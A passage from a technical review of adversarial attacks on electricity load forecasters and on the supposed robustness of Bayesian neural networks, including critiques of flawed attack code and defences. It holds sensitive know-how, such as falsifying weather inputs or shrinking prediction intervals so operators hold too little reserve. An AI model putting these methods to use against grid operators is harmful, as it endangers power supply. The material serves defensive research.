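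The attacker rarely gained from blocking more than three inputs, and for some hours no choice of inputs moved the forecast in the desired direction. Replacing blocked inputs with zeros made the attack stronger than replacing them with averages. Xu and Teng scaled each weather input to run from 0 to 1, so a zero stands for the lowest value on record, and a missing temperature looks like extreme cold. Blocking was about as effective at raising the forecast as altering every weather input by a tenth of its range. An attacker trying to lower the forecast did more damage when free to block up to six inputs than when altering them.

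Xu and Teng then trained the network to minimise the sum of its errors on clean data, under the worst upward attack and under the worst downward attack. This generally cut the attack's effect by more than half, but made forecasts on clean data less accurate. They report a 1 per cent increase in MAPE, meaning percentage points. On the test data, the clean MAPE rose from 6.07 per cent to 6.95 per cent after training with zeros and to 6.88 per cent after training with averages, which are relative increases of 14.5 and 13.3 per cent.

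The two figures also measure different things. Xu and Teng measure the attack's effect as the shift from the network's own clean forecast, not as an error against the real load. Suppose an attack shifts the forecast by 20 per cent, and training halves this but adds 0.9 percentage points of error to every forecast. If the errors simply add up, training lowers the average error only when the attacker hits more than about 9 per cent of forecasts. An operator might still accept the added error, since a few very large errors can do more harm than many small ones.

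The tests covered both substitute values, zeros and averages. The network trained with zeros performed better against attacks with averages than the network trained on those attacks. Xu and Teng also computed attacks that alter inputs but did not report how the trained networks performed against them, so the results show robustness only to missing weather data, not to false weather data.

Solving the mixed-integer program for all 32,000 examples took half an hour per training round, or 1.7 minutes with parallel computing. Six inputs have only 64 possible combinations, so running the small network on each one would also find the worst case. This is impossible on larger problems, where Stratigakos and Andrianesis warn that repeated mixed-integer programs may also be too slow. For wind-power forecasts, they use a greedy search that repeatedly removes the input whose loss does the most damage.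 With 40 inputs, this takes at most 820 trials instead of about a trillion, but it can miss inputs whose loss is harmful only in combination.

The operator also has the advantage here of being able to see when an input is missing. Stratigakos and Andrianesis built models whose weights change according to which inputs are missing. When only the latest measurement was missing, these models did as well as the usual practice of filling gaps, and they did much better when data were missing for longer.

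### Does robustness always cost accuracy?

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, report a case where adversarial training improved accuracy on clean data. They trained a state-space network, which carries a running summary of past values, to forecast one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead. Their attacker had no fixed limit on how much it could alter the inputs, but it had to avoid triggering a detector. After further training on these attacks, the network's mean absolute error on clean data fell from 48.2 to 46.4, which Anand and Pappas attribute to less overfitting.

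The difference is about 4 per cent, and the evaluation used only 50 points in the year. The comparison also did not include a network given the same amount of extra training on clean data, which might have improved as much. For the electricity data, Anand and Pappas do not report the original network's error under attack, so the benefit of the defence is unknown.

They do give that figure for three other data sets, and the error under attack fell on all of them. On river flow, however, the network became more sensitive to the attack, which added 2.8 to the error, up from 1.4. The error under attack still fell because the clean error dropped from 10.6 to 7.4. Anand and Pappas also devised an attack that rescales the inputs without access to the model, but on these three data sets they report its effect only for networks without adversarial training.

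Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, reject adversarial training for large pretrained forecasters because it can overfit to familiar attacks and takes too much computation. They leave the forecaster unchanged and put a detector in front of it, then smooth suspicious inputs using a similar clean period from the same customer. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average. The detector scored above 0.91 on every combination of data set and attack, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. But the detector also learns from labelled attacks, so it could overfit in the same way.

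The repair step reduced the squared difference between attacked and clean inputs by up to 83 per cent, but this figure does not measure the effect on the forecast. Since $\sqrt{0.17} \approx 0.41$, the remaining input changes can still be about 41 per cent of their original size. If they keep their original pattern, they shift a linear forecaster's output by about 41 per cent as much as before.

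## Proofs and re-tests of robustness in Bayesian neural networks

Adversarial training makes a forecaster less sensitive to attacks by including them in its training data. A Bayesian neural network might become less sensitive without such training, because its prediction averages over many weight settings and some of their sensitivities cancel. Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups reported that Bayesian networks are robust for this reason, and one group proved a version of the claim for infinitely large networks. Re-tests of ordinary-sized networks have since found little or no such protection.

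### Sensitivities that cancel

Suppose three linear forecasters sampled from a posterior respond to two inputs with sensitivities of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) MW per unit. An attacker who may change each input by one unit can move them by 3, 3 and 2 MW if they are used singly. Their average has sensitivities of (2, 0), so the same attacker can move it by only 2 MW. In general, with $g_{s,i}$ as the sensitivity of sampled network $s$ to input $i$,

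$$\sum_i \left|\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} g_{s,i}\right| \le \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i |g_{s,i}|.$$

To first order, an attack on the averaged forecast never does more damage than the average damage from attacking each forecaster separately, which is 2.67 MW here. Averaging removes the response to the second input, because the forecasters disagree about it, but leaves the full response to the first, because they agree. If the first input is temperature and demand really does depend on it, the forecast should respond to it, but an attacker can still exploit that response.

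Sampled networks differ most where the training data do not determine the weights. In the two-bus case, noiseless readings lie on the plane $z_1 = z_2 + z_3$, and the learned estimator $\hat{\theta}_1 = z_1 + \lambda(z_1 - z_2 - z_3)$ fits them for every value of $\lambda$. A Bayesian version might use independent zero-mean Gaussian priors with equal variance on the three weights. The training data contain no information about the response at right angles to the plane, so the posterior for that response is the same as the prior and symmetric about zero. An estimator with $\lambda = 10$ is therefore as probable as one with $\lambda = -10\tfrac{2}{3}$, whose response at right angles to the plane is exactly opposite. The two average to $\lambda = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, the least-squares estimator. A perturbation of up to 0.005 per reading changes its estimate by at most 0.0067, compared with 0.155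 for $\lambda = 10$.

Averaging does nothing against false readings that stay on the plane, such as the injection $Hc$.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended this idea to neural networks. They assume that real inputs lie on a smooth surface $\mathcal{M}$ with fewer dimensions than the input space, as the noiseless readings do. They also assume unlimited training data, a network with unlimited units trained to convergence, a flat prior and the exact posterior. Their theorem states that the average gradient of the loss is then zero at almost every point of the surface:

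$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_u \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(u), y)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for almost every } u \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited data and units, every sampled network has zero loss on the whole surface. The loss therefore doesn't change along the surface, and any remaining gradient is at right angles to it.
2. For each such network there is another that gives the same outputs on the surface and has the opposite gradient at right angles. To construct it, one adds a function that is zero on the surface and slopes away from it.
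3. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they have the same posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

The last step has a gap. Even if every network has an opposite, the cancellation also requires the opposites to have the same total probability as the originals. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the cancellation claimed in 2020 as a conjecture and proves it under more specific assumptions, namely independent Gaussian priors, infinite width and data on a linear subspace (a flat surface).

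An infinitely wide network with such priors behaves as a Gaussian process, a model whose average prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs:

$$\bar{f}(u) = \sum_n \alpha_n K(u, u_n).$$

The weights $\alpha_n$ do not depend on $u$, and $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. For a fully connected network, $K$ depends only on the products $u^{\top}u$, $u^{\top}u_n$ and $u_n^{\top}u_n$. A small step from $u$ in a direction $v$ at right angles to the surface changes the first product by about $2v^{\top}u$ and the second by $v^{\top}u_n$. Both changes are zero because $u$ and $u_n$ lie on the surface. The average prediction therefore has no slope in that direction, however few training examples there are. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that this holds only for the average and that the individual networks' gradients still vary.

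A vanishing loss gradient protects a forecaster less than it seems to. The attacker in the Swiss simulation follows the gradient of the forecast, not of the loss, and only the component of that gradient perpendicular to the surface vanishes.

Bortolussi and colleagues measured both parts in a regression problem with two inputs that were always equal in the training data. The table gives the average size of each part for networks with one hidden layer. They sampled the Bayesian networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with an assumed noise of 0.4.

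| Hidden units | Bayesian, off the surface | Ordinary, off the surface | Bayesian, along the surface | Ordinary, along the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

The Bayesian networks were much less sensitive off the surface, as the theorem predicts for very wide networks. But the ordinary networks also improved with width, and the response along the surface hardly changed.

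### Why a finite network can still fail

Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reaches the limit in their theorem, and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network comes. They also point out that the fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny average gradient can direct a full-sized attack.

The theorem also covers only points on the surface, so the gradient may not be zero once projected gradient descent has left it. The forecast that is flat at 19 degrees but rises once the temperature passes 20 shows the same problem in one dimension.

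Averaging a finite number of sampled networks also leaves some sensitivity to attack. Suppose the sampled networks' sensitivities to each of 24 inputs vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10 MW per unit. The average of 100 networks still has a sensitivity of about 1 MW per unit to each input, of either sign. An attacker who knows which 100 networks the operator uses can shift each input by one unit in the direction that matches its sign and move the forecast by about 19 MW, a tenth of the change possible against a single network. For all but small networks, the operator also has to sample from an approximate posterior, to which the proof does not apply.

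### The 97 per cent result

Carbone and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They attacked 500 images with 15 steps of projected gradient descent and let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still classified 97 per cent of the images correctly. Random changes of the same size reduced accuracy further, to 85 per cent. They took this as evidence that the gradient had vanished. It could equally mean that the attack was not working, since an effective search should find changes at least as harmful as random noise.

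Feng and colleagues found several errors in the published code that weakened the attack. One involved the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. A Bayesian network applies it before averaging, so its output is already a set of probabilities, but the attack code applied it again. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which makes even a certain prediction look uncertain and distorts the gradient the attack uses.

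The code also averaged the gradients of the networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Suppose three networks give the right class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. Lowering the third to 0.00001 raises the average loss by 1.5, but the average probability stays at 0.60 and the classification doesn't change. An attack on the average loss can waste its budget in this way. The networks' scores were also so large that many gradients rounded to zero.

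Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and scaled down the scores while computing the attack. They then tested the altered images on the original network.

| Posterior approximation | Attack | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Projected gradient descent | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | Fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.45% |
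| Variational inference | Projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The fall from 97 to 2.19 per cent is due partly to the coding errors and partly to a stronger attack. Feng and colleagues used 40 steps instead of 15, and their appendix gives a budget of 0.3, three times the original. A change of 0.3 in every pixel also defeats ordinary networks almost completely, so a comparison at that budget could not show a modest advantage for Bayesian networks. Their tests with smaller budgets are more informative for grid data, where an attacker may be able to change values by only a few per cent. Those tests showed no marked advantage for Bayesian networks either, although accuracy varied considerably with the random seed and the training settings.

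They also trained new networks with four approximations to the posterior and attacked them on three image datasets. On MNIST, projected gradient descent cut accuracy from 99.3 to 0.6 per cent for a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 99.3 to 1.1 per cent for an ordinary network. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had only about 100,000 parameters, so larger ones remain untested.

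Bortolussi and colleagues report that, under projected gradient descent at the original budget of 0.1, their network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept an accuracy of 86 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for variational inference and 33 per cent for ordinary training. Their formula for the attack still averages the separate gradients, so these figures probably overstate the robustness of the Bayesian networks. A query attack also did less damage to the Bayesian networks, which rules out some coding errors, but the attack would also fail against a network whose outputs barely change near the clean image.

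Feng and colleagues say that they dispute these experiments, not the theorem. The theorem can be correct for infinitely wide networks and still give no useful protection to a network with 100,000 parameters.

### Uncertainty under attack

A Bayesian neural network that misclassifies an attacked input could still be useful if its prediction were highly uncertain. Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that epistemic uncertainty helps to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Their test also included images with random noise, and Feng and colleagues found that the code had clipped the pixel values of these images to between 0 and 1, although the values were on a scale of 0 to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical, and the network's predictions for them were highly confident. After Feng and colleagues corrected this and other errors, detection was no better than chance.

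In their own test, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected those with the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If the attack always succeeds, a perfect detector scores about 87.5 per cent, random rejection scores 50 per cent, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5 per cent. The strongest attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to make the prediction wrong and another 40 to reduce the network's uncertainty, within the same perturbation budget.

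| Posterior approximation | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60% | 41% |
| Dropout sampling | 27% | 29% |
| Variational inference on the weights | 20% | 25% |
| Variational inference on the outputs | 18% | 24% |

Most of the scores are far below 50 per cent, so rejecting images by their uncertainty discarded mainly clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than chance on digits, so a more accurate posterior may help, but it did worse than chance on clothing. Even attacks designed only to make the prediction wrong often left the network's uncertainty low.

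The three linear forecasters show how this can happen. Raising both inputs by one unit shifts their forecasts by 3, 1 and 2 MW. The average shifts by 2 MW, and the disagreement between the forecasts reveals the attack. Raising only the first input shifts all three forecasts by 2 MW. The error in the average is the same, but the forecasts agree as closely as before, so the epistemic uncertainty does not rise.

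### Rules for a fair test

From these failures Feng and colleagues drew up seven rules for testing a Bayesian network:

1. Attack the averaged prediction that the network actually gives, not the average loss of its members.
2. Make sure that the code applies the softmax only once.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, which otherwise adjust to each batch of test data, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
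4. Watch the gradients during the attack. If they vanish, look for a numerical fault.
5. Raise the budget to see whether the network ever breaks. If it doesn't, attack one or several fixed networks from the posterior.
6. If projected gradient descent fails, try a standard suite of stronger attacks.
7. Attack everything the operator relies on, including the uncertainty estimate.

The second rule does not apply to a load forecaster or a learned estimator, because neither has a softmax. The first is easier to follow, because the gradient of an average forecast is the average of the gradients. An attacker who pushes the forecast up or down therefore cannot make the mistake in the 2020 code. An attacker who uses squared error must still distinguish the error of the average forecast from the average of the networks' errors, because the latter includes the spread between the networks.

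### Training a Bayesian network on attacks

If averaging alone does not give robustness, engineers can add attacks to Bayesian training. *Adv-BNN* (2018) combines adversarial training with variational inference. In the notation used here, it looks for the distribution $q$ over the weights that solves

$$\min_q\ \sum_n \max_{\|\delta_n\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(u_n+\delta_n), y_n)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

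where the last term penalises distance from the prior. Training alternates between projected gradient descent on the inputs and ordinary gradient steps on $q$. The paper reports significant improvements over standard adversarial training on three sets of images.

In *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019), Zimmermann attacked Adv-BNN with gradients averaged over several draws of the weights, and its robustness fell considerably. Averaging strengthens the attack because a gradient from a single draw partly reflects peculiarities that the next draw doesn't share. Feng and colleagues add that the remaining robustness may come entirely from the adversarial training, not the random weights.

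They also object that the result is not Bayesian inference in the usual sense. Variational inference approximates the posterior given the real data, but this method replaces the data with adversarial examples that change during training. Its output may still be useful, but there is less reason to trust its spread as a measure of uncertainty.

Certified training uses guaranteed bounds on the network's output instead of attacks. The usual technique, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single values. If a unit computes $\max(0, 2a-b)$ and an attacker can choose $a$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the output lies between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains the network's output under any attack within the budget, and training penalises the worst value in that range. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues adapted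 this to Bayesian networks in 2021. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes their method as sampling sets of weights during training and computing the bounds for each resulting network.

Averaging the bounds on the separate networks gives a valid but loose bound on their average forecast. For the three linear forecasters, the separate bounds of 3, 3 and 2 MW average to 2.67 MW, although no attack can move the average forecast by more than 2 MW. The bound is loose because it does not account for the cancellation that motivates the Bayesian approach.

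Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the 2021 code. They report that these errors raised the measured accuracy of a network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from about 6 per cent to 40 per cent on images of clothing. Certified bounds do not depend on the attack code, so these errors do not undermine them. But certified bounds cover much smaller changes than the usual tests on images do. That may matter less for grid data if the operator's other checks limit an attacker to small changes.

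*Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites later work by the same researchers on certifying iterative predictions, where each output becomes part of the next input. Some load forecasters predict several hours ahead in this way, so a small error in the first hour can grow.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from images to regression, which is closer to forecasting. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes attacks that push predictions towards a chosen target. The first experiments attacked Bayesian linear regression, whose posterior has an exact formula. An attack of length 0.5 (the square root of the summed squared changes) reduced the average distance from the target from 5.96 to 3.52 on data about the heating load of buildings, and from 2.27 to 0.025 on house prices. Because the posterior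 was exact, approximation error cannot explain these results, so the attack must have exploited the response that the sampled models share.

They then attacked a small Bayesian neural network that rates wine from 11 laboratory measurements. The attacker tried to raise a wine's expected value from about 1.4 to 3, and an attack of length 0.5 was enough. The attack worked almost as well without knowledge of the network's architecture. It missed the target by 0.73 with only a third of the training data, and by 1.36 with only the seven least informative measurements. Feng and colleagues had left open whether an attacker needs access to the posterior, and in this example the attacker did not need it.

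Arce and colleagues also attacked the network's uncertainty estimates. They found it easier to make a network uncertain about genuine digits than to make it confident about unfamiliar letters. If an operator sets aside uncertain forecasts, an attacker might therefore be able to get accurate ones rejected.

The choice of prior may also affect robustness. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), networks with a regularised horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights strongly towards zero, had the fewest unsafe outcomes under attack, and networks with a Gaussian prior had the most. The test applied the fast gradient sign method to each of 100 sampled networks separately and then combined the outcomes. It therefore breaks the first of Feng and colleagues' rules and measures the robustness of the individual networks rather than that of their average. In the example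 of the three forecasters, this method would give 2.67 MW instead of 2 MW.

For linear models, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds the attack into the likelihood using an exact formula for the worst case. The resulting posterior was consistently more robust in the experiments. The paper also proves bounds on the expected error on new data under attack, but these don't limit the error of any single forecast.

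Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, respond to the objection that adversarially trained networks are not properly Bayesian. They make the attacker part of the statistical model and treat each training answer $y_n$ as if it had come from an attacked input $u'_n$, which they draw at random from a distribution of possible attacks:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\prod_n \mathbb{E}_{u'_n \mid u_n, \theta}\left[p(y_n \mid u'_n, \theta)\right].$$

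This is a genuine posterior, although they approximate it by variational inference. If the distribution contains only the worst attack and the posterior shrinks to a single set of weights, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

They tested two versions on the heating-load data. One draws from a mixture of known attacks, and the other trains a second neural network to produce attacks. The table gives the root-mean-square error under attacks of length 2.

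| Training | Clean inputs | Projected gradient descent | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, no defence | 2.32 | 8.55 | 9.73 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 2.41 | 6.26 | 8.59 |
| Mixture of known attacks | 2.27 | 2.93 | 4.69 |
| Attacks from a second network | 2.25 | 3.71 | 5.91 |

The undefended Bayesian network's error almost quadrupled under projected gradient descent, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' results on images. Both defences prevented most of this increase without visibly raising the error on clean inputs. This suggests they mainly removed sensitivities the network did not need for accurate predictions.

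The comparison with ordinary adversarial training is less convincing, because that network was trained only on one-step attacks. Its accuracy on digits was 14 per cent under projected gradient descent. Adding random noise to the same one-step attacks in training raised this to 67 per cent, but neither figure shows how a network trained on stronger attacks would perform. The mixture was also trained on projected gradient descent and PGD+, so the second network's attacks are a fairer test of its robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

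The heating-load data describe each of 768 buildings by eight features. They contain no sequence of past loads or weather forecast, so an attacker cannot spread small coordinated changes over many hours the way the attacks on load forecasters do.

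## Bayesian training of load forecasters

Engineers built Bayesian load forecasters to put a range around each forecast, before anyone proposed them as a defence. In *Using Bayesian Deep Learning to Capture Uncertainty for Residential Net Load Forecasting* (2020), Sun, Zhang and colleagues predicted the next day's net load for a group of Australian homes, which is what the homes draw from the grid after using the output of their solar panels. Clouds make net load harder to predict than ordinary demand, and most utilities don't meter the panels.

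Sun and colleagues sorted the homes into clusters with similar daily patterns, forecast each cluster's load and added up the forecasts. Their forecaster was an LSTM with a probability distribution over its weights. It also estimated the noise in the load from the inputs, so it gave both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It outperformed the other methods they tried, and separate readings of solar output improved its forecasts further.

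A Bayesian forecaster can give a prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the actual load with a stated probability. In the first section's example, three sampled networks gave an average forecast of 10,100 MW with a total standard deviation of 171 MW. If the errors are Gaussian, the 95 per cent interval runs from 9,765 to 10,435 MW. For the other input in that example, on which the networks disagreed far more, it runs from about 8,300 to 11,900 MW. A good interval has the right coverage (the share of actual loads that fall inside it) and is also narrow, since an interval from zero to the grid's total capacity would cover every load but be useless to the operator.

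Sun and colleagues list six weaknesses of deep learning, including that adversarial examples easily mislead it. They set out to address only three of the others: opaque models, poor estimates of uncertainty and the need for large data sets. But they also argue that a Bayesian forecaster can alert the user to bad data, because it will show high epistemic uncertainty when its inputs are very unlike the training data. They mean extreme or unreasonable values, whereas an attacker would choose false values that look ordinary.

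### A Bayesian method aimed at attackers

Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning*, proposed Bayesian training specifically to protect load forecasters. (This is not the Zhou who led the Vanderbilt studies.) According to the abstract, they prove that their method makes forecasts more robust against various attack objectives without making them less accurate. They also propose an approximate version that trains faster. In their experiments, it was more robust than four recent robust forecasting methods and kept its accuracy when there was no attack.

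The proof covers an idealised case. The evidence for ordinary conditions comes from experiments on the approximate version, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the networks tested.

The abstract doesn't specify the training objective, the theorem's assumptions, the type of approximation, the data, the attacks or the four rival methods. It also contains no error figures, so the claimed improvement could be large or small. There is no known public code for the method, and no known later study that uses it as a baseline.

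A general property of averages makes the theoretical claim plausible. If $\bar f$ is the average forecast of $S$ sampled networks, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s - y)^2 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s - \bar f)^2.$$

Suppose the networks forecast 10,000, 10,100 and 10,200 MW and the load turns out to be 10,150 MW. Their mean squared error is 9,167 MW², and the variance between their forecasts is 6,667 MW². The average forecast misses by 50 MW, so its squared error is 2,500 MW², which equals the mean squared error minus the variance. Because variance cannot be negative, the average forecast is at least as accurate as the networks typically are, whether or not an attacker has altered the inputs. To first order, it is also no more sensitive to an attack than they typically are.

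But an operator would compare the Bayesian forecaster with a single well-trained network, not with a typical network drawn from the posterior. If the posterior is broad or poorly approximated, many of the networks drawn from it may be worse than the well-trained one, and the formula does not guarantee that their average forecast is better.

The choice of baseline also matters. Many of the robust forecasting methods published by 2022 were robust regressions, which would be weak baselines in a test with altered inputs. A network with adversarial training would be much harder to beat.

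### The attack gradient for an average forecast

The re-tests of Bayesian image classifiers found that some published attacks had followed the wrong gradient. An attacker who only pushes a load forecast up or down, as Chen and colleagues did in the Swiss study, can't make this mistake, because the gradient of the average forecast is simply the average of the gradients. With squared error, it matters which is averaged. The gradient of the average forecast's squared error is $2(\bar f - y)\nabla_u\bar f$, but the average of the separate networks' gradients is

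$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}2(f_s-y)\nabla_u f_s = 2(\bar f-y)\nabla_u\bar f + \nabla_u \operatorname{Var}_s(f_s).$$

The last term steers the attack towards inputs on which the networks disagree. This uses part of the perturbation budget without moving the average forecast, and it widens the prediction interval. A test that used this gradient would overstate how robust a Bayesian forecaster is and how well its uncertainty detects attacks.

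Suppose a forecaster averages the forecasts of two networks. Network A's forecast is 300 MW too high and falls by 10 MW for each extra degree. Network B's forecast is 100 MW too high and rises by 20 MW per degree.

| Change in temperature | Error of A | Error of B | Error of the average | Gap between A and B | Mean squared error of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 50,000 |
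| One degree up | 290 | 120 | 205 | 170 | 49,250 |
| One degree down | 310 | 80 | 195 | 230 | 51,250 |

An attack on the networks' mean squared error lowers the temperature, which improves the operator's forecast and makes the networks disagree more. The harmful attack raises the temperature and makes the networks disagree less.

Arce and colleagues give a correct version for an attacker who wants to move the average forecast to a chosen value $G$. The gradient, $2(\bar f - G)\nabla_u\bar f$, is a product of two averages over the posterior, and they estimate each average from its own random draws. Using the same $N$ draws for both adds, on average, $1/N$ of the unwanted variance term. This is 2 per cent of the term with 50 draws and all of it with one, so code that draws one network at each step and differentiates its squared error includes the whole term.

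In the abstract by Zhou and colleagues, "various attacking objectives" could cover both directional and squared-error attacks. If they used directional attacks, this error could not have occurred. The abstract also doesn't mention whether the attacker could sample from the posterior, which can greatly change the result of a test.

Suppose that each network sampled for the earlier load forecaster, which has 24 temperature inputs, responds to each temperature by 5 MW per degree, plus a random amount that differs between networks with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The random parts cancel in the average, so an attacker who shifts every temperature by one degree in the worst direction moves the average forecast by 120 MW. An attacker who has only one sampled network picks the right direction for about 69 per cent of the temperatures and moves the average by about 46 MW. With the average gradient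 of 25 networks, the attacker reaches about 119 MW. Testing the Bayesian forecaster only against the single-network attack would therefore overstate its robustness.

An outside attacker may not need the posterior. If a forecasting service returns the average of its sampled networks, the attacker can measure the gradient of that average directly with the query attack from the Swiss study. Drawing new weights for every request would add noise, but the attacker could reduce it by repeating each query and averaging the responses.

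The closest tests with published figures are still those by Arce and colleagues on the heating load of buildings. The errors in those tests were large, so they give no reason to expect that Bayesian averaging alone would protect a load forecaster.

### Does a wide interval warn of an attack?

A Bayesian forecaster could still be useful under attack if its interval widened enough to warn the operator. Debnath and Mia (2026) provide some evidence on unusual inputs in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*. A transformer is a network that learns which parts of its input to emphasise. Debnath and Mia made theirs Bayesian by using dropout sampling, putting distributions over the weights of some layers, and adding random noise to the scores that determine how much emphasis each part of the input gets.

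The Bayesian transformer's intervals covered 89.6 per cent of actual loads during heatwaves and 90.1 per cent during cold snaps, compared with 64.7 and 67.2 per cent for an ordinary LSTM. Debnath and Mia conclude that epistemic uncertainty widens the intervals when inputs are unfamiliar. Coverage alone can't establish this, because intervals that are wide every day would also cover most loads in a heatwave. The two forecasters also have different architectures, so the Bayesian part may not account for the whole gap.

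A heatwave is also easier for the forecaster than an attack, because the forecaster receives the true temperatures and they are unusual. An attacker can add 4°F to a mild day's temperatures, and the result looks like a slightly warmer mild day, of which the training data contain many examples.

Bayesian linear regression, where the interval has an exact formula, shows how little it may widen. For inputs $u$, the variance of the prediction is

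$$u^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}u + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\Lambda$ is a matrix that grows with the amount of training data. The first term is the epistemic part. Arce and colleagues simulate a case with 700 training examples, two inputs with a standard deviation of 1, true sensitivities of −1 and 2, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose both inputs are really zero, so the right forecast is about zero, and an attacker makes a change of length 1 in the worst direction. The false inputs are about −0.45 and 0.89, which are quite ordinary values.

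The attack shifts the forecast by 2.24, more than two standard deviations of the noise, but raises the total standard deviation only from 1 to about 1.0007. The 95 per cent interval therefore moves with the forecast while staying almost the same width, and it contains the actual value only about 39 per cent of the time. The standard deviation barely rises because the training data closely constrain the model's forecasts for inputs like these.

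A neural network's prediction interval can respond more strongly to a changed input, because the sampled networks' forecasts may differ close to the training data. An attacker who knows this can look for a change that shifts all the forecasts together, as the stronger attacks on image classifiers did.

An attacker can also falsify a load forecaster's weather inputs by attacking the weather model that produces them. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) attacks GenCast, a weather model that produces many possible forecasts by gradually turning random noise into weather maps. It reports that small, deliberate changes to the observations fed into GenCast could alter its forecasts of extreme weather while barely changing the observations' statistics. Earlier attacks on renewable energy forecasts assumed that the attacker could directly change a forecast or the records of past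 generation. If a utility used weather from an attacked model, the temperature, wind and humidity might all be false but still consistent with one another, in which case the load forecaster would probably not show unusual uncertainty.

When the interval does widen, the operator can't tell why from the width alone, because a heatwave, a public holiday and an attack could all have the same effect. That matters less if the operator's response is just to hold more reserve, which would help in each case.

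### Attacks on the interval

Once operators use the interval to decide how much reserve to hold, an attacker can do damage by changing the interval and leaving the central forecast alone. Let $D$ be the extra generation that turns out to be needed, $c_R$ the cost of holding a megawatt of reserve and $c_S$ the cost of being a megawatt short. The reserve $R$ with the lowest expected cost satisfies

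$$P(D > R) = \frac{c_R}{c_S}.$$

If a shortage costs ten times as much as reserve, the operator should accept a 10 per cent chance of running short. With a Gaussian forecast error of 150 MW, that takes 192 MW of reserve. If an attack shrinks the stated standard deviation to 50 MW, the operator holds only 64 MW, and the real chance of running short rises to about 33 per cent. The central forecast is as accurate as before, so MAPE would not reveal the attack. An attacker who inflated the standard deviation would instead make the operator pay for unneeded reserve.

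*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) shows the same dependence without an attacker. The study generated possible load curves for the next 24 hours in two ways and sized the reserve from them, aiming for a shortfall rate of 10 per cent. Drawing each hour independently produced curves that varied more from hour to hour than the real load, and led to a reserve of 9.43 kW with a shortfall rate of only 3.3 per cent. The second method, the Schaake shuffle, puts the hourly values into an order copied from past load curves. It led to a reserve of 7.59 kW with a shortfall rate of 7.6 per cent, and cost about 11 per cent less.

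The shuffle changes only which hourly values go together, so two forecasts can have the same interval for every hour and still require different reserves. An operator who checked the intervals hour by hour could therefore miss an attack that changed how one hour's load depends on the previous hour's.

Researchers have begun to design attacks on the probability distributions that forecasters produce. RESHAPE, which Chen, Chen and Sun published in *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid* in 2026, attacks probabilistic forecasts of wind power. Chen, Xie and colleagues describe it as a distributional attack intended to damage economic dispatch. They don't report the size of the damage or whether the forecaster was Bayesian, so their description isn't evidence of how well the attack works. Operators who use load forecasts also need wind forecasts, because they have to meet whatever demand wind power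 doesn't cover.

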